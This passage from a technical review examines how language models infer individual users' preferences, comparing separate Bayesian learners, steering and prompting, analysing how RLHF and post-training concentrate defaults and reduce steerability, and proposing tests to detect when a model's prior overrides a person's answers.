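where μ₀ is the first estimate and λ sets how strongly the profile stays near it. The second term works like a prior, because the profile moves away from the first estimate only if the person's answers fit another one clearly better.

The learner can predict answers by itself. Xu and colleagues also trained a network to convert the profile into a steering vector for Llama 3 8B. The steered model answers the survey without seeing the person's answers. For comparison, they put all of the roughly 130 known answers into Llama's prompt. The table shows each method's accuracy on the person's other answers, and how each method did when given another respondent's answers instead.

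| | Person's own answers | Another person's answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate learner alone | 78.9% | 70.2% | 8.7 points |
| Llama steered by the profile | 64.9% | 62.6% | 2.3 points |
| Llama with the answers in its prompt | 62.3% | 60.4% | 1.8 points |

Steering Llama scored 2.6 points higher than prompting it, but the learner alone scored 14 points higher than steered Llama. Always giving the most common answer would have been right about 73% of the time, a baseline neither version of Llama reached. The learner scored 72.7% with no information about the person, so most of its lead comes from learning how people usually answer.

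The person-specific gain in the last column removes most of that advantage, and the learner still gained several times as much from the person's own answers as Llama did. On questions that divided the population, the learner gained 16.0 points, compared with 4.6 for Llama with the answers in its prompt and 3.6 for steered Llama. The answers therefore contained information that Llama did not use when they were in its prompt. Steered Llama also failed to use some of the information the learner had already extracted, since its steering vector came from the learner's own profile.

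The same profile can be used to choose questions. At each step, the program picks the question expected to reveal the most about the answers it has to predict, and it stops when no remaining question is likely to reveal much. Xu and colleagues report that one question gave 43.5% of the improvement that steered Llama gets from a person's full set of answers, and two gave 70.1%. The program stopped after an average of 8.1 of the 131 questions, which gave 93.5%.

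The full improvement was only about three percentage points, though. We can infer this from the program's final lead of 1.65 points over a standard adaptive questionnaire, which had recovered 42.2% of the improvement. Two answers are also especially informative in this survey because many of its answers are correlated. The profiles steered Llama mainly along an axis from religious traditionalism to its opposite, so the answer to a well-chosen question about religion is a good predictor of the rest. The same two answers would be misleading for someone with an unusual combination of views.

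### What majority views lose

An average can hide opposite effects on people who hold common views and people who don't. Xu and colleagues therefore separated answers that matched the most common one from those that didn't, in both the World Values Survey and PrimeX, a dataset of 858 Americans' opinions on subjects such as medicine and science. In PrimeX, the known answers covered 18 general beliefs about the world, such as whether it is a safe place.

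| | Accuracy on minority views | Change on minority views | Change on majority views |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeX, steered Llama | 24.4% | +11.2 points | −3.7 points |
| PrimeX, answers in the prompt | 18.1% | +15.4 points | −7.8 points |
| World Values Survey, steered Llama | 40.7% | +6.4 points | −0.3 points |

The changes are relative to a version of each method that had no information about the individual. In PrimeX, 38% of answers were minority views, so out of 1,000 answers, steering corrected about 43 minority views and introduced errors on about 23 majority views. Putting the individual's answers in the prompt corrected about 59 and introduced errors on about 48.

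The beliefs in the prompt did shift Llama's answers, and on minority views they shifted them further than steering did, but Llama had difficulty telling which answers should change. A test of minority views alone would have rated prompting as the better method by this measure, because prompting made results worse only on majority views. The loss of 0.3 points on the World Values Survey could be chance.

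For that survey, the paper's figures on in-context learning conflict. In one set, Llama gained 1.8 points overall when given a person's own answers rather than another person's, but the breakdown by minority and majority views implies that it lost 3.5 points. The PrimeX comparison is safer to rely on, but even there, steered Llama got about three quarters of minority views wrong.

### Giving the model the conclusion

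*Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (Gan, Tang and Liu, 2026) tested a setup in which a separate learner infers the user's preferences and the learner's conclusion is then added to the prompt. The test used simulated users of a personal agent, a program that carries out requests by choosing among software tools. Each kind of request could go to any of six tools. Nine requests in ten did not name a tool, so the agent had to learn the user's habits from whether each choice was right.

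A simple statistical learner tracked which tools had worked for each user. In one version, GPT-5.2 received the learner's estimates as percentages and chose the tool. In another, the learner chose, and GPT-5.2 intervened only when the request named a tool. The table gives regret, which here is the number of wrong choices in 500 requests. Some users always wanted the same tool for a given kind of request, while other users' preferences varied.

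| | Users with fixed habits | Users who varied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with no history | 376.0 | 375.5 |
| GPT-5.2 with the statistics in its prompt | 266.0 | 327.1 |
| Learner alone | 137.1 | 279.2 |
| Learner chooses, GPT-5.2 handles named tools | 122.4 | 256.8 |

GPT-5.2 did worse when given the statistics than the learner did alone. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because each version learned from the results of its own choices. When GPT-5.2 ignored a good suggestion, the learner missed a chance to confirm it, which made later percentages less accurate.

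Gan and colleagues avoid this problem for Qwen3 30B by comparing the model's choice with the learner's top choice at each request. They presented the statistics as percentages, raw counts, or verbal grades such as "strongly preferred", and also tried a strict instruction to pick the highest percentage unless the request named a tool. On requests that named no tool, Qwen departed from the top choice between 61% and 87% of the time, depending on the wording, and 69% of the time under the strict instruction. It was right in 41% to 46% of cases when it followed the statistics and in 12% to 17% when it didn't.

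Gemma 2 9B had the same trouble with flights, even when the prompt described the traveller's preferences. Having a separate learner do the updating is therefore not enough if the model still makes the choice. Qiu and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model to update and choose better.

The advantage disappears when the request shows what the user wants. Gan and colleagues rewrote the requests to describe the right tool's particular abilities without naming it. Qwen then chose correctly 93.4% of the time with no history. Adding the statistics lowered this to 77.0%, and letting the learner choose lowered it to 62.5%. When only a third of the requests were rewritten, letting the learner choose was still slightly better than any alternative. A product that elicits preferences needs to handle both kinds of evidence, because the film viewer might click on three descriptions or simply say that she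 likes to know the ending.

### What the learner knows about other people

A fair objection to this comparison is that most of these learners were trained on data from a population, whereas a language model given one person's answers was not. A learner trained on thousands of respondents learns from the data which answers tend to go together, and so how strongly one answer counts as evidence about another. In Bayesian terms, it has better likelihood ratios as well as a better prior. Its success shows that a person's answers are informative when combined with those patterns, but a language model could fail to match it even while correctly using all the information it has.

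The objection applies fully to the survey comparison, less to the study of personal agents, where the learner started from nothing, and hardly at all to the work of Arcanjo and colleagues. They also measured what population data would add. By log-loss, Qwen's prior was worth a survey of 6 to 38 people, depending on the choices involved. By accuracy, it was worth about six people at most, except for beer, where it was worth about 65. In a similar comparison in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, a standard learning program needed only about 75 other people's responses to a question to predict answers as accurately as the digital twins did, though it needed about 200 to match the twins' correlation with people's answers.

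So a learner often needs only a modest amount of population data, which a developer could collect from a few dozen willing users. This data is useful partly because it shows which preferences vary together. When Arcanjo and colleagues kept Qwen's estimates but took the pattern of variation from real people, accuracy on credit cards after 11 choices rose from 70.9% to 77.5%. A developer who has no such data, and only a few answers from each person, has less reason to expect a separate learner to outperform the model.

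The choice of models also limits the case for doing the updating outside the model. All the steering experiments used Llama 3 8B, which is small and old. Qwen3 32B ran without reasoning. Arcanjo and colleagues obtained priors from seven other models but did not test how well those models learned from choices in the prompt. GPT-5.2, the most capable model in any of these comparisons, is well behind the leading models of December 2026. Filbry and colleagues found that newer models can update much better when they reason or run code. When a model can write and run its own statistical learner, the distinction between updating inside and outside the model becomes less clear.

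### Preferences that are missing from the list

A separate learner can also override a person if it has no way to represent what they want. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that their ten features were fixed before the first question. The learner therefore cannot learn a preference for anything else, just as the robot that carried cups could not learn a preference about distance from the table.

These learners can fail even with the right list of features, because they add the features up. Suppose Ben wants endings revealed only for long films, and a learner has one weight for "reveals the ending" and another for "long film". When Ben compares two descriptions of the same film, the length term cancels out of θ·φ(a) − θ·φ(b), leaving only the weight for endings. If half of his answers concern long films and half short ones, that weight settles at zero, the learner predicts 50% for every film,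 and more answers only narrow the estimate around that wrong value.

Adding a feature that is present only when the description of a long film reveals the ending would solve this. With a weight of −2.2 for endings and +4.4 for the combination, the learner would predict that Ben wants the ending 10% of the time for short films and 90% for long ones. But somebody has to think of that feature. A language model could propose it after seeing that Ben's answers do not fit, and Handa and colleagues suggest expanding the list of features in this way when the learner remains uncertain. That would work poorly for Ben, because the learner becomes confident that he doesn't care about endings, so it would be better to expand the list when the learner's predictions keep being wrong.

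*From Weights to Words* (2026) gives people a chance to notice such mistakes. After each choice, the system shows in plain language what it would infer, and the person can confirm or edit the statement before it affects the estimate. Ben could reject the claim that he likes endings revealed. However, the statements cover only dimensions that the method has already discovered, and the learner ignores everything else about the options. If the combination of film length and endings is not one of those dimensions, Ben can still reject the claim about endings, but he has no statement he can edit to explain why it is wrong.

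## Training experiments: how post-training affects a model's ability to adapt

A separate learner works around a language model's prior without changing it. To change the model itself, a developer needs to know which stage of training made the prior so strong. Post-training could strengthen the expectations a model forms in pretraining, or it could make the model worse at using its prompt. In the earlier experiments, instruction tuning made PaLM's prior harder to override with flipped labels, but Gemma 2 9B learned flight preferences no better without instruction tuning.

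### How a small reward gap becomes a large gap in odds

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to score answers as those people would. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a model trained on the score alone would end up giving only the top-scoring answer, even if the scores captured people's preferences perfectly. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the original model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If r is the score, training maximises

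average r − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ original model)

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. The best possible solution gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(β·r). Korbak and colleagues show that this is Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the scores as the evidence. For two answers whose scores differ by Δ, it becomes

new odds = original odds × exp(βΔ)

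Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. A standard reward model converts these shares into a score gap of ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If the original model gives both kinds of answer equally often, the odds of a direct answer after training are 1.5 to the power of β. The last column of the table shows how many judgments, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, a user who prefers caveats would have to supply to raise the probability of caveats above 50%.

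| β | Odds in favour of direct answers | Share of answers with caveats | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 40% | 1 |
| 5 | 7.6 to 1 | 12% | 3 |
| 10 | 58 to 1 | 1.7% | 6 |
| 20 | 3,325 to 1 | 0.03% | 12 |

At β = 1 the model reproduces the raters' split, and at β = 10 a preference held by two in five raters almost disappears. The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores, so none of these values is typical of real training. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that when the penalty is weak, the objective itself specifies a concentrated distribution, so better optimisation would not prevent the concentration. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes a different penalty, designed to keep the model's answers in the same proportions as the raters' preferences.

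The last column assumes that the reward model favours direct answers by the same margin whatever the user has said. Under that assumption, post-training changes the prior but not the weight given to the user's judgments. If the reward model gives caveats a higher score for a user who has asked for them, training helps the model adapt. The formula also treats every prompt separately, whereas a real network uses the same parameters for all of them. Training could therefore also reduce the weight given to the user's judgments, and only experiments can show whether it does.

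### Released models before and after instruction tuning

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Spectrum Tuning*. They distinguish two uses of examples. In capability elicitation, examples bring out a skill or fact the model already has, and the model can reasonably be confident of one right answer. In-context steerability is how far information in the prompt can move a model away from its default answers, for instance towards one person's film ratings. This distinction resembles the one between task recognition and task learning, but Sorensen and colleagues compare different tasks instead of changing the labels.

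Their collection, Spectrum Suite, contains more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. In many, a model must predict one person's survey answers, film ratings, votes on political proposals or judgments of hateful comments. Others involve numbers drawn from an unknown distribution, or texts such as haiku. Each prompt describes the task and gives examples from the same person or source, up to 1,024 tokens. For each instruction-tuned model, the researchers tried three prompt formats and used the best.

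On Spectrum Suite, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Nearly all the others showed no significant change. Two of the seven improvements came from predicting which chatbot answer a person would prefer, which is close to what post-training rewards. On eight ordinary capability tests, instruction tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2, so it had not damaged the general ability to use examples.

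Accuracy often fell only slightly, but confidence changed considerably. The table shows results for individual respondents to the World Values Survey, including results from a version of each model that Sorensen and colleagues trained themselves. The typical probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to people's actual answers, calculated from the reported log-loss.

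| | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, accuracy | 42.1% | 40.4% | 42.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, typical probability | 22% | 1.7% | 26% |
| Qwen3 14B, accuracy | 41.1% | 40.6% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3 14B, typical probability | 18% | 1.3% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | 41.6% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, typical probability | 21% | 17% | 24% |

Instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen picked the right answer almost as often as before tuning, but gave it very little probability when they were wrong. So they would be worse at deciding when to ask another question, even where their top choices stayed the same.

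Sorensen and colleagues suggest three possible causes: priors too strong for examples to override, too much training on tasks with a single right answer, and overfitting to particular benchmarks. They leave it to future work to determine which is responsible. Their scores also average over prompts with different numbers of examples, so a low score could mean that a model starts from a worse prior or that it learns less from each example.

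Post-training can't be the main reason models do poorly on the flight task from Qiu and colleagues, because the pretrained models did poorly too. They were right 41% to 44% of the time, compared with 40% to 41% for the instruction-tuned models and 33% for random guessing. Instruction tuning mostly made the models more confident in their mistakes.

### How much adaptation training can restore

Spectrum Tuning, the training method in the same study, trains a pretrained model on sequences of answers from one person or source, in random order. The loss is computed only on the answers. The model must predict the first answer from the task description alone, so it does best by matching the distribution of answers in the population. For later answers, it does best by updating on the earlier ones. Training therefore rewards both an accurate prior and good use of evidence.

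On multiple-choice tasks from sources absent from training, the method mostly restored the pretrained model's accuracy but rarely exceeded it. Of 15 comparisons with the pretrained models, accuracy was about the same in 10, better in 3 and worse in 2. Log-loss was better in 14. In one of the two worse cases, on flights, Llama's accuracy fell from 42.0% to 33.4%, about the level of guessing.

A variation on the experiment suggests that instruction-tuned models can recover the ability to give sensible probabilities. Sorensen and colleagues scaled log-loss so that their standard method scored 1.00. On this scale, the instruction-tuned models scored 2.62, and applying Spectrum Tuning to those same models brought this down to 1.08.

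Much of the gain on these tasks may come from practice with the format rather than from learning how people differ. In another variation, training on 3,900 sequences of ordinary capability questions in the same format gave a log-loss of 1.03, the same as training on an equal amount of Spectrum Suite data. The Spectrum Suite data did help the models match the spread of opinion in a population when they had no examples.

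Spectrum-tuned Gemma is much worse at chat than the instruction-tuned version, scoring 5.9 against 53.8 on AlpacaEval 2. Spectrum-tuned models are useful for predicting what a person would choose, but a product would probably need another model to talk to the person.

### Training a model towards one side

Released models differ from their pretrained versions in many ways at once, so comparing them doesn't show what causes the loss. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models themselves, changing one thing at a time. They used 2,953 everyday dilemmas from CDEval, a benchmark built on six dimensions of cultural difference. Each dilemma has two reasonable answers, one for each side of a dimension. For example, a traveller can plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible, and a team member who disagrees with the leader can speak up or defer.

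For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, making 12 copies per model, and tested them on dilemmas held out of training. These included every dilemma about work or family. The models were GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. Dierking and colleagues measured three things:

- the default, or how often the model chose the trained side when the prompt named no side
- steerability, or the share of dilemmas on which it followed instructions to take either side
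- recognition, or the share on which it could identify which answer expressed each side

The table shows Llama's averages when the researchers trained it directly on the chosen side's answers. For the last column, they started training from the models in the middle column.

| | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default to the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
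| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Steerability had already dropped to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 training steps. The loss was just as severe on work and family dilemmas, so the models had not merely memorised answers. Copies trained against the original model's inclination also lost steerability, which means post-training can reverse a prior as well as strengthen one.

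Direct preference optimisation targets the same penalised objective but learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. When GPT-4.1 mini was trained this way, its default moved almost completely to the trained side at every β. Steerability stayed above 80% at β = 0.5 but fell below 25% at β = 20. A developer could therefore give a model a strong default that users can still change, if the training pressure is mild enough.

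The researchers also trained Llama with reward models and simulated disagreement among raters by reversing the labels on a random 25% or 45% of the questions. At the highest pressure, the default reached 93% with 25% of the labels reversed, compared with 92% with none reversed and 70% with 45% reversed. The reward models explain most of this. With 25% reversed, they still favoured the majority's side on nearly every question. For acceptance of hierarchy, for example, the typical reward gap was 0.23, which multiplies the odds by about 100 at β = 20. With 45% reversed, the gap was 0.01, which multiplies the odds by 1.2. Unlike these random reversals, a real minority that disagreed about particular subjects would leave a pattern in the data that a reward model might learn.

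### Can't or won't

When a model doesn't take the side a user asks for, it may be unable to tell which answer matches that side ("can't"), or it may be able to tell and still choose the other answer ("won't"). Dierking and colleagues separate these cases by comparing steerability with recognition on the same dilemma. On most of the dilemmas where steering failed, recognition failed too, so by this measure the usual problem was "can't". On a smaller group, the models recognized the matching answer but still didn't choose it.

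They then trained the final Llama models only on recognition questions, with correct answers for both sides. As the table shows, this also restored steerability, and the default mostly stayed where it was. The exceptions were the model trained towards short-term goals, which chose its trained side only 35% of the time afterwards, and the one trained towards competition and success, which did so 74% of the time.

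Dierking and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that losing recognition causes the loss of steerability. The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so training on one may help directly with the other.

Ignorance alone also can't explain a score of 11%, because a model that guessed would identify both sides correctly on a quarter of dilemmas. A model that had learned to pick the trained side's answer in any two-option question would score zero on both steerability and recognition, even if it still understood both sides. Written answers support this reading. On a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested side, Llama's answers in favour of the opposing side fell from 6.28 to 5.12, which is still above neutral, yet the same models almost never chose that side's option when they saw two options. Much of the apparent inability may therefore be a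 habit of picking the trained side's option, which would also explain why a little training removed it.

A smaller experiment on real political disagreements gave less clear results. It used survey questions on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans disagree. Before any training, Llama gave the liberal position on 82% of these questions and was already hard to steer, being steerable on only 46%. One-sided training lowered steerability to 31% but raised recognition from 13% to 33%, so the two can move in opposite directions. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66%.

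It is unclear how much of this applies to commercial models. Dierking and colleagues say that their set-up is not meant to describe deployed models, whose training combines many objectives and values. Before they trained GPT-4.1 mini further, it was still highly steerable after OpenAI's ordinary post-training, so post-training does not always have this effect. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) found that training on preference comparisons made OLMo 3 7B harder to steer and that later training in reasoning made it easier. However, all of the effects were small, and the paper steered the model by changing its internal activity instead of its prompt.

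The steering test is also easier than value elicitation because the prompt states which side to take, so the model doesn't have to infer it from a person's answers. A model that fails this test will presumably also fail with sparse answers, but a model that passes may still fail with them.

Another of their proposals changes the training objective so that the default doesn't become so one-sided. The developer specifies how often each perspective should appear, and training penalises departures from that target. If p is the share that ordinary training would give a perspective and q is its target share, the new share is proportional to

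p^(1−a) × q^a, with a = β/(β + η)

where a smaller η means a stronger penalty. In the example with β = 10, ordinary training leaves 1.7% of answers with caveats. With a target of 40%, η = 10 raises this to about 10% and η = 1 to about 32%. A user who prefers caveats would then need four judgments or two, down from six. Dierking and colleagues tried a practical version in two settings and moved the default closer to the target in both. They have yet to show that this preserves steerability.

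### Reward models that take examples

A conventional reward model gives an answer the same score no matter who asked for it. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, instead built one that is given examples of someone's choices before it scores a new pair of answers. They started from pretrained versions of Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B to avoid preferences left by post-training.

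For each pair, the model produces a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible every probability from 0 to 1 is. The centre of the curve is the predicted probability that the person will prefer one of the answers, and its width expresses uncertainty. Training rewards the model for predicting recorded choices but penalises curves that differ from a flat one, with a penalty that shrinks as the number of examples N grows. The best predicted probability for a recorded choice is then

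(1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With their preferred value of 0.1, this is 92% after one example and 99.4% after 16, so the model never has a reason to become completely certain.

In one test of the penalty, Hong and colleagues reversed a share of the examples and checked whether the model followed the reversed preference in the same proportion of new cases. With 32 examples of choices about safety, the average error was 10 percentage points with the penalty and 25 without it. On moral dilemmas, the error fell from 9.9 points with 8 examples to 7.6 with 64. When they reversed every example, so that all of them favoured harmful or dishonest answers, the model followed the reversed preference up to 89% of the time.

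Matching proportions is a sensible goal for a group with mixed views, but not always for one person. Suppose six of a person's eight choices follow one rule and two follow its reverse. If people follow their own rule 90% of the time, the odds in favour of the more common rule are 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. The best prediction is that the person will keep following that rule with occasional mistakes, whereas matching proportions would predict that they reverse it a quarter of the time.

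This approach also needs many examples to match an ordinary, fixed reward model. On RM-Bench, a general test of reward models, its accuracy was 60.5% with one example, 65.7% with four and 70.8% with 64, while an ordinary reward model scored 70.2% with none. For common preferences, a fixed reward model is the better choice until someone has supplied dozens of examples. Reading examples has an advantage for people who disagree with the majority, but Hong and colleagues tested this mostly with reversals of familiar standards, which are closer to minority preferences than to idiosyncratic ones.

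### Protecting the rarest preferences

Personalised reward models can also be biased towards the majority, because common preferences supply most of their training data. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measures how common a user's preferences are with a support rate, which is the share of other users who would have made the same choice, averaged over the pairs of answers the user judged. This requires no information about age, politics or nationality.

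One of the two datasets, based on a benchmark called Personal-LLM, has 100 simulated users, and the 15% with the lowest support rates form the minority. The other, DSP, has 500 simulated users who each prefer one of five styles of answer. Three of these styles have only 5% of users each.

PAFO trains a personalised reward model on all users, then trains specialist copies on minority users alone. It then trains one final model to reproduce the judgments of whichever specialist suits each user, while still fitting the recorded choices. The final model doesn't need a label for the user's group. The table gives accuracy for minority and majority users. All results use Qwen3 4B as the underlying model.

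| | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Personalised model that PAFO builds on | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Same model, minority data weighted more | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

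Most of the improvement over the standard reward model comes from personalisation. PAFO adds just under five points for minorities on each dataset, which on Personal-LLM is 14 more correct predictions out of 300. It did not make predictions worse for the majority, whereas giving minority data more weight lowered accuracy for the majority by two points on DSP. PAFO improved predictions for minorities only about a third as much as the specialists did.

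Personalisation did not always help, however. Two other personalised methods scored 50.3% and 34.0% for the Personal-LLM minority, worse than a model that ignores individual differences. A developer who checked only the methods' accuracy for the majority, 86.7% and 88.8%, would have missed this problem.

These minorities are also easier to serve than their low support rates suggest. Each Personal-LLM user's taste is a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models, and Zhao and colleagues chose the weights so that nearly every user follows just one. The rarest 15% therefore share a few recognisable tastes. The final model also trained on 20 choices from every user in the test, compared with the film viewer's three judgments, and learned a separate set of numbers for each user.

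## How to detect that a prior has overridden a person's answers

A model may predict a person's preferences wrongly because its prior is accurate but the answers are few, because the prior is overconfident, because the model gives the answers too little weight, or because it never considered what the person wants. Retraining the model, adding a separate learner and asking more questions fix different faults, so a developer needs to know which fault the model has before choosing among them. Six tests help distinguish these causes. They all use held-out answers, which the person has given but the model has not seen, and the later tests are hard to interpret without the earlier ones.

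### Changing whose answers the model sees

The researcher first runs a no-answers baseline, in which the model predicts every held-out answer without seeing any of the person's answers, and compares the model's probabilities with how people in general answer. If 2% of viewers like to know the ending before watching and the model predicts 0.1%, its prior is overconfident, however well it updates afterwards. If the two figures match, the researcher can rule out an overconfident prior.

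Recording the model's probabilities is better than recording a single answer. A model that gives one option 55% and the other 45% will answer differently in about half of all pairs of runs, and a researcher could mistake this for learning. The order of the options can also affect its answer, so Dierking and colleagues present each question in both orders and average the probabilities.

The next test measures the model's accuracy with the person's answers in the prompt, then with a stranger's answers to the same questions. The difference is the person-specific gain. It excludes what the model would learn from anyone's answers, such as the survey's format or common responses. In the World Values Survey experiment by Xu and colleagues, a person's own answers raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy by 8.9 points on minority views and 8.0 points on majority views over a prompt with no answers. Compared with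 a stranger's answers, the person's own answers raised accuracy on minority views by only 2.0 points and lowered it on majority views by 5.6 points. Even by the paper's conflicting overall figure, a gain of 1.8 points, most of the apparent learning about the person came from seeing anyone's answers.

A researcher can test whether a model uses a person's answers by replacing them with a stranger's and comparing the model's probabilities on held-out questions. The researcher should average over several strangers, because one who happens to think like the person supplies nearly the same evidence. If the probabilities stay the same, the model is ignoring what distinguishes the person from the strangers. An accurate prior isn't enough to explain this result unless the answers carry no information about the held-out questions.

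Reversing all of the person's answers gives a sharper contrast, and it can separate the prior from the weight of the evidence. Suppose a reversed answer is as strong evidence against a preference as the original was in its favour. If the answers have a combined likelihood ratio of E, the model's odds are

odds with real answers = prior odds × E

odds with reversed answers = prior odds ÷ E

Multiplying the two lines gives the square of the prior odds, and dividing them gives the square of E. Suppose a model puts the probability of a preference at 30% with the real answers and 10% with the reversed ones, which are odds of 3/7 and 1/9. Its prior odds are then about 0.22, a probability of 18%, and E is about 2. If the person gave five answers that should each have doubled the odds, E should have been 32. The model's prior may be reasonable, but the model is giving the answers far too little weight.

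The symmetry assumption is often only roughly true. In the film example, choosing the description that reveals the ending doubles the odds that a viewer likes to know endings, but choosing the other one divides them by three. Reversed answers may also describe an implausible person, whose answers a model could reasonably give less weight. And a model that merely copies the most common label will seem to respond to the reversal, so the prompt has to mix the positions of the options. Xu and colleagues use the same idea in training, where they create "mirror users" with reversed answers and train their separate learner to give them opposite profiles, which discourages it from ignoring the individual.

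### Adding answers one at a time

The researcher can also repeat the prediction after each new answer and plot the log odds. The table shows the log odds this would give for the film viewer. Each of her choices should add one bit in favour of her true preference.

| | Log odds with no answers | Added by each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate prior, full weight | −5.6 bits | 1 bit |
| Overconfident prior, full weight | −10.0 bits | 1 bit |
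| Accurate prior, half weight | −5.6 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Preference not considered | too low to measure | 0 bits |

After six choices, the models in the second and third rows both still predict that she wants the ending hidden, one because it started with too low a probability for the correct answer and the other because it is raising that probability too slowly.

Real curves are less tidy, because later examples add less than earlier ones, as Bigelow and colleagues found, and models favour the most recent examples, as Kossen and colleagues found. The researcher should therefore average over several orders. More answers can also help for reasons unrelated to their content. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3 Sonnet followed a user's first stated preference more often after the user had stated others on unrelated topics. To estimate how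 much of the rise is unrelated to what the user's answers say, the researcher can plot a second curve by adding a stranger's answers one at a time.

A flat curve suggests that the right preference is missing from the possibilities considered. Xu and colleagues tested a standard adaptive questionnaire that places each person at one point on a single scale. On the World Values Survey, it recovered 33.5% of the available improvement after one question and 34.8% after ten. The next nine answers added little, probably because a single scale can't represent most of what distinguishes people's values. For someone like Ben, who wants endings only for long films, the curve may rise even though the model is learning the wrong rule. The researcher would notice only by plotting long and short films separately.

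### Scoring the answers that set a person apart

Overall accuracy can hide an override because the baseline already predicts most of a person's answers correctly. Suppose a person has 40 held-out answers to two-option questions. The baseline gets 30 right, and the other 10 are disagreement items, on which the person's answer differs from the baseline's. After seeing some of the person's other answers, the model corrects 3 of these 10 but gets 1 of the other 30 wrong.

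| | Number | Right without the person's answers | Right with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement items | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Other items | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| All items | 40 | 30 (75%) | 32 (80%) |

The model is still wrong on 7 of the 10 answers where this person differs from its prior. A developer who saw only the rise from 75% to 80% might miss this and conclude that personalisation is working.

Neither number is very informative for one person. If each of the four changed predictions were equally likely to help or hurt, there would be a 31% chance that at least three helped, so the rise in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The rescue rate of 3 out of 10 has a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%, so the model might rarely adapt or might usually do so.

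The evidence that the changes were not random is slightly better. If the model had changed four of the 40 predictions at random, three or more would have been disagreement items only about 4% of the time. But a stranger's answers might have led to the same corrections, so a comparison with a stranger's answers is still necessary.

Measuring a rescue rate of 30% to within 5 percentage points takes about 320 disagreement items, or 32 people like this one. Even a margin of 10 points would require about 320 held-out answers from a single person. Researchers therefore have to pool results across people, and because one person's answers are correlated, the pool should be somewhat larger than this calculation suggests. Xu and colleagues account for this correlation by resampling whole people instead of separate answers when they calculate their intervals.

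The pool should consist of people who are similar in ways that affect the result, such as how many answers they gave and how common their choices are. A pooled rescue rate of 30% could mean 60% for people with minority preferences and zero for an equally large group with idiosyncratic preferences. People in the second group have little in common, but a researcher can still group them by how poorly the known patterns predict their answers.

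Selecting disagreement items also biases the test. The baseline scores zero on them by definition, so any change to a two-option prediction is an improvement, and the researcher has to check the corruption rate on the other items too. Xu and colleagues also score contested questions, which in the World Values Survey are those that split the population about 71 to 29 or more evenly. This selection doesn't depend on the answer the model has to predict, but it includes many questions on which the person holds the common view.

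The other 30 answers also matter because a model can apply a preference too widely. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 1,227 pairs of situations. The prompt states a user's preference that should guide the reply in one situation but not in the other. For example, one user drinks only hand-poured coffee but has just enough credit left for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

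When the models wrote their own replies, they used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs. These figures exclude replies that covered both possibilities, some of which may have been sensible. The default clearly did not override the preference here, and the models would have scored highly on a test limited to situations where the preference applies. Most models distinguished the situations better when choosing from ready-made replies, so a test should use the same format as the product.

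### Describing the person's view

If the model still gets the disagreement items wrong, the last test is to describe the person's view to the model and ask which option expresses it. Dierking and colleagues use this recognition question in their "can't" or "won't" comparison. Asking about the opposite view as well shows whether the model always picks the same option.

A model that can't recognise a view is unlikely to infer it from a few answers. If it recognises the view and applies it when told to, the problem is in inferring the view from the answers, and the earlier tests indicate whether the prior or the weight is the cause. If it recognises the view but doesn't apply it, as may have happened with Gemma 2 9B in the flight task, more answers will not help.

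| Reason the prior wins | Baseline | Effect of the person's answers | View described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate prior, few answers | Matches the population | As large as Bayes' rule requires | Recognised |
| Overconfident prior | Too extreme | As large as Bayes' rule requires | Recognised |
| Underweighted evidence | Matches the population | Too small | Recognised |
| Preference not considered | Almost no probability for the preference | None, or towards a familiar type | Often not recognised |

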